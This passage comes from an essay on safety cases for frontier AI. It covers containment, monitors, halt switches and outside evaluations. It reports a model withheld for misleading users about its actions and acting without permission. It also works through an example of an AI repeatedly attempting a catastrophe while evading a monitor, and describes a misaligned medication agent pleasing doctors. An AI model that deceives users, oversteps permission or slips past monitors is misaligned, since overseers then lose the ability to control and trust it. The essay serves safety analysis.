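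The guidelines also have headings for "residual risk completeness" and for pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has gone wrong and work out why. Pre-mortems are the part of OpenAI's proposals most like the open-ended search that de Jong recommends. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, approves of the guidelines as an aspiration but worries that they rely on enumerating things. He also wants OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Safety engineers would call this a near miss, and logging near misses is one of the few ways to find hazards that an analysis has missed before they hurt someone.

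By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its staff, and another before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually try to break out of the research environment. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* adds that, in internal use, OpenAI watches particularly for models that bypass restrictions, leak data or send sensitive information to unauthorised places. Most of these failures could happen without a catastrophic capability.

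The containment and monitoring layers may be less independent than they look. A more capable model is better at finding gaps in its containment. OpenAI has found that monitoring also gets harder as models become more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Greater capability therefore weakens both layers at once, making it a common cause of failure.

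OpenAI says less about safeguards that act when they shouldn't. It can now stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a halt order. A mistaken halt in research mostly wastes time and money. If the company built a similar switch for its customers' agents, a mistaken halt could stop the medication agent at every hospital that used it. The switch would therefore need its own entry in the safety case.

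Outside assessors are also concentrating on misalignment and the safeguards against it. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to examine its models and complement its safety cases. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. These claims don't cover unintentional errors or outages.

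### Is it enough to cover misalignment?

A safety case that covers deception already covers hazards from one very important kind of failure, because a misaligned model fails to do what people intend. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it sometimes misled users about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both are corrupt failures, since the model did something that nobody wanted.

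There are also good reasons to put catastrophes first. The world may not recover from the worst AI disasters, whereas a hospital can learn from its first wrongful hold. The developer of a general-purpose model also can't analyse every use of it, and medicine and transport already have rules for ordinary failures.

The opposing argument is that a safety case limited to catastrophes can succeed while many people are harmed. If wrongful holds cause eight harmful events a year at each of the 300 hospitals, the total is 2,400 a year. None of these counts towards the objective that Buhl and colleagues sketch, because no single event kills 1,000 people. The agent still prevents a net 77 harmful events a year at each hospital, or 23,100 in total, so these figures don't show that the hospitals should give it up. But a safety case that omits the 2,400 events caused by wrongful holds gives nobody a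 reason to reduce them.

How much priority the catastrophes deserve depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. A 1% chance each year of an event that kills a million people averages 10,000 deaths a year, which would outweigh the wrongful holds. At one in 10 million, the average is one death every ten years. Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe may seem infinite, in which case multiplying it by even a tiny probability gives infinity and makes every other hazard on the list look trivial. They suggest using the British test of grossly disproportionate cost instead.

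Ordinary failures can also make a catastrophe more likely. Clymer and colleagues consider a developer who shuts everything down as soon as it catches an AI system attempting a catastrophe. The AI wins only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If the attempts are independent, then:

chance of catastrophe, given that attempts occur = P(success) ÷ (P(success) + P(caught))

Suppose an AI keeps trying to cause a catastrophe until it succeeds or is caught. Each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, a 49% chance of being caught, and a 50% chance of failing unnoticed. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. Now suppose that in one deployment in 50, a configuration mistake silently turns off the monitor. In those deployments the AI is never caught, so it eventually succeeds. The overall chance of catastrophe rises to 0.98 × 2% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 4%. The monitoring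 fault roughly doubles the risk, although the model's capabilities and goals are unchanged.

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's preparedness framework, says AI companies need to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that an inevitable human error doesn't lead to disaster (People Matters, *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*). Designing those layers requires listing the errors they need to guard against.

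A catastrophe could also happen without misalignment. According to InfoCom, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. In their scenario nothing has failed in the usual sense, so analysts would need a method such as STPA.

The case for listing both kinds of hazard and then ranking them is stronger than the case for using the ranking to decide which to list. Developers should probably spend most of their effort on catastrophes, but even to assess those, they need to know how their monitors, test environments and halt orders could fail.

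### Equipment, controller or safety function

Some of the disagreement comes from treating the model as different things. Fowler's three roles from IEC 61508 help to separate them.

| Role of the model | Example | Original danger | Danger from failed safety functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous equipment | A model in a capability test | What the model might do if nothing restrained it, including misaligned behaviour | The containment or the monitor fails, or a halt comes at the wrong moment |
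| Control system | A model that writes prescriptions | Wrong prescriptions, or none during an outage | The checks on its prescriptions miss a mistake or block a correct order |
| Safety function | The medication agent | Doctors' dangerous prescriptions | The agent misses one, or holds a drug that a patient urgently needs |

Most frontier safety cases treat the model as hazardous equipment, like the nuclear power station whose electricity Fowler left out of the safety analysis. For such equipment, a list of dangerous capabilities is a sensible start because it describes the danger before anyone adds safeguards. But IEC 61508 includes fault conditions even at that stage, so a case that covers only capabilities has done only part of the first step. The standard later requires engineers to limit how often the safeguards fail dangerously. When the model is treated as hazardous equipment, its misalignment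 is part of the original danger that the safeguards are meant to reduce.

If the model is a control system, its reliability also matters. A model that writes prescriptions can harm patients by making mistakes or by stopping. An inability argument doesn't work here, because the hospital needs the model to be good at its job. If the model is a safety function, loss and corrupt failures reduce its benefit, and misalignment could cause either. A misaligned medication agent might let dangerous orders through to please doctors, or hold too many to look vigilant.

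The same model can be both hazardous equipment and a safety function. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. A model that monitors a copy of itself may overlook an unauthorised attempt because it shares the weakness that led the copy to make it, just as the hospital's checker repeated some of the agent's misreadings. Analysts who list the model in only one of these roles will miss this kind of failure.

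The roles also suggest who should list which hazards. A developer is best placed to analyse the model as hazardous equipment, along with the tests and safeguards around it. The hospital knows what a wrongful hold does to a patient with sepsis. Neither is clearly responsible for listing an update that changes the agent at all 300 hospitals at once. The developer could list "an update changes how the model behaves for many customers at once" as a hazard without knowing about any particular hospital. It could then release each update to a few customers first, tell the rest when it is coming, and keep the old version available for those that find a problem.
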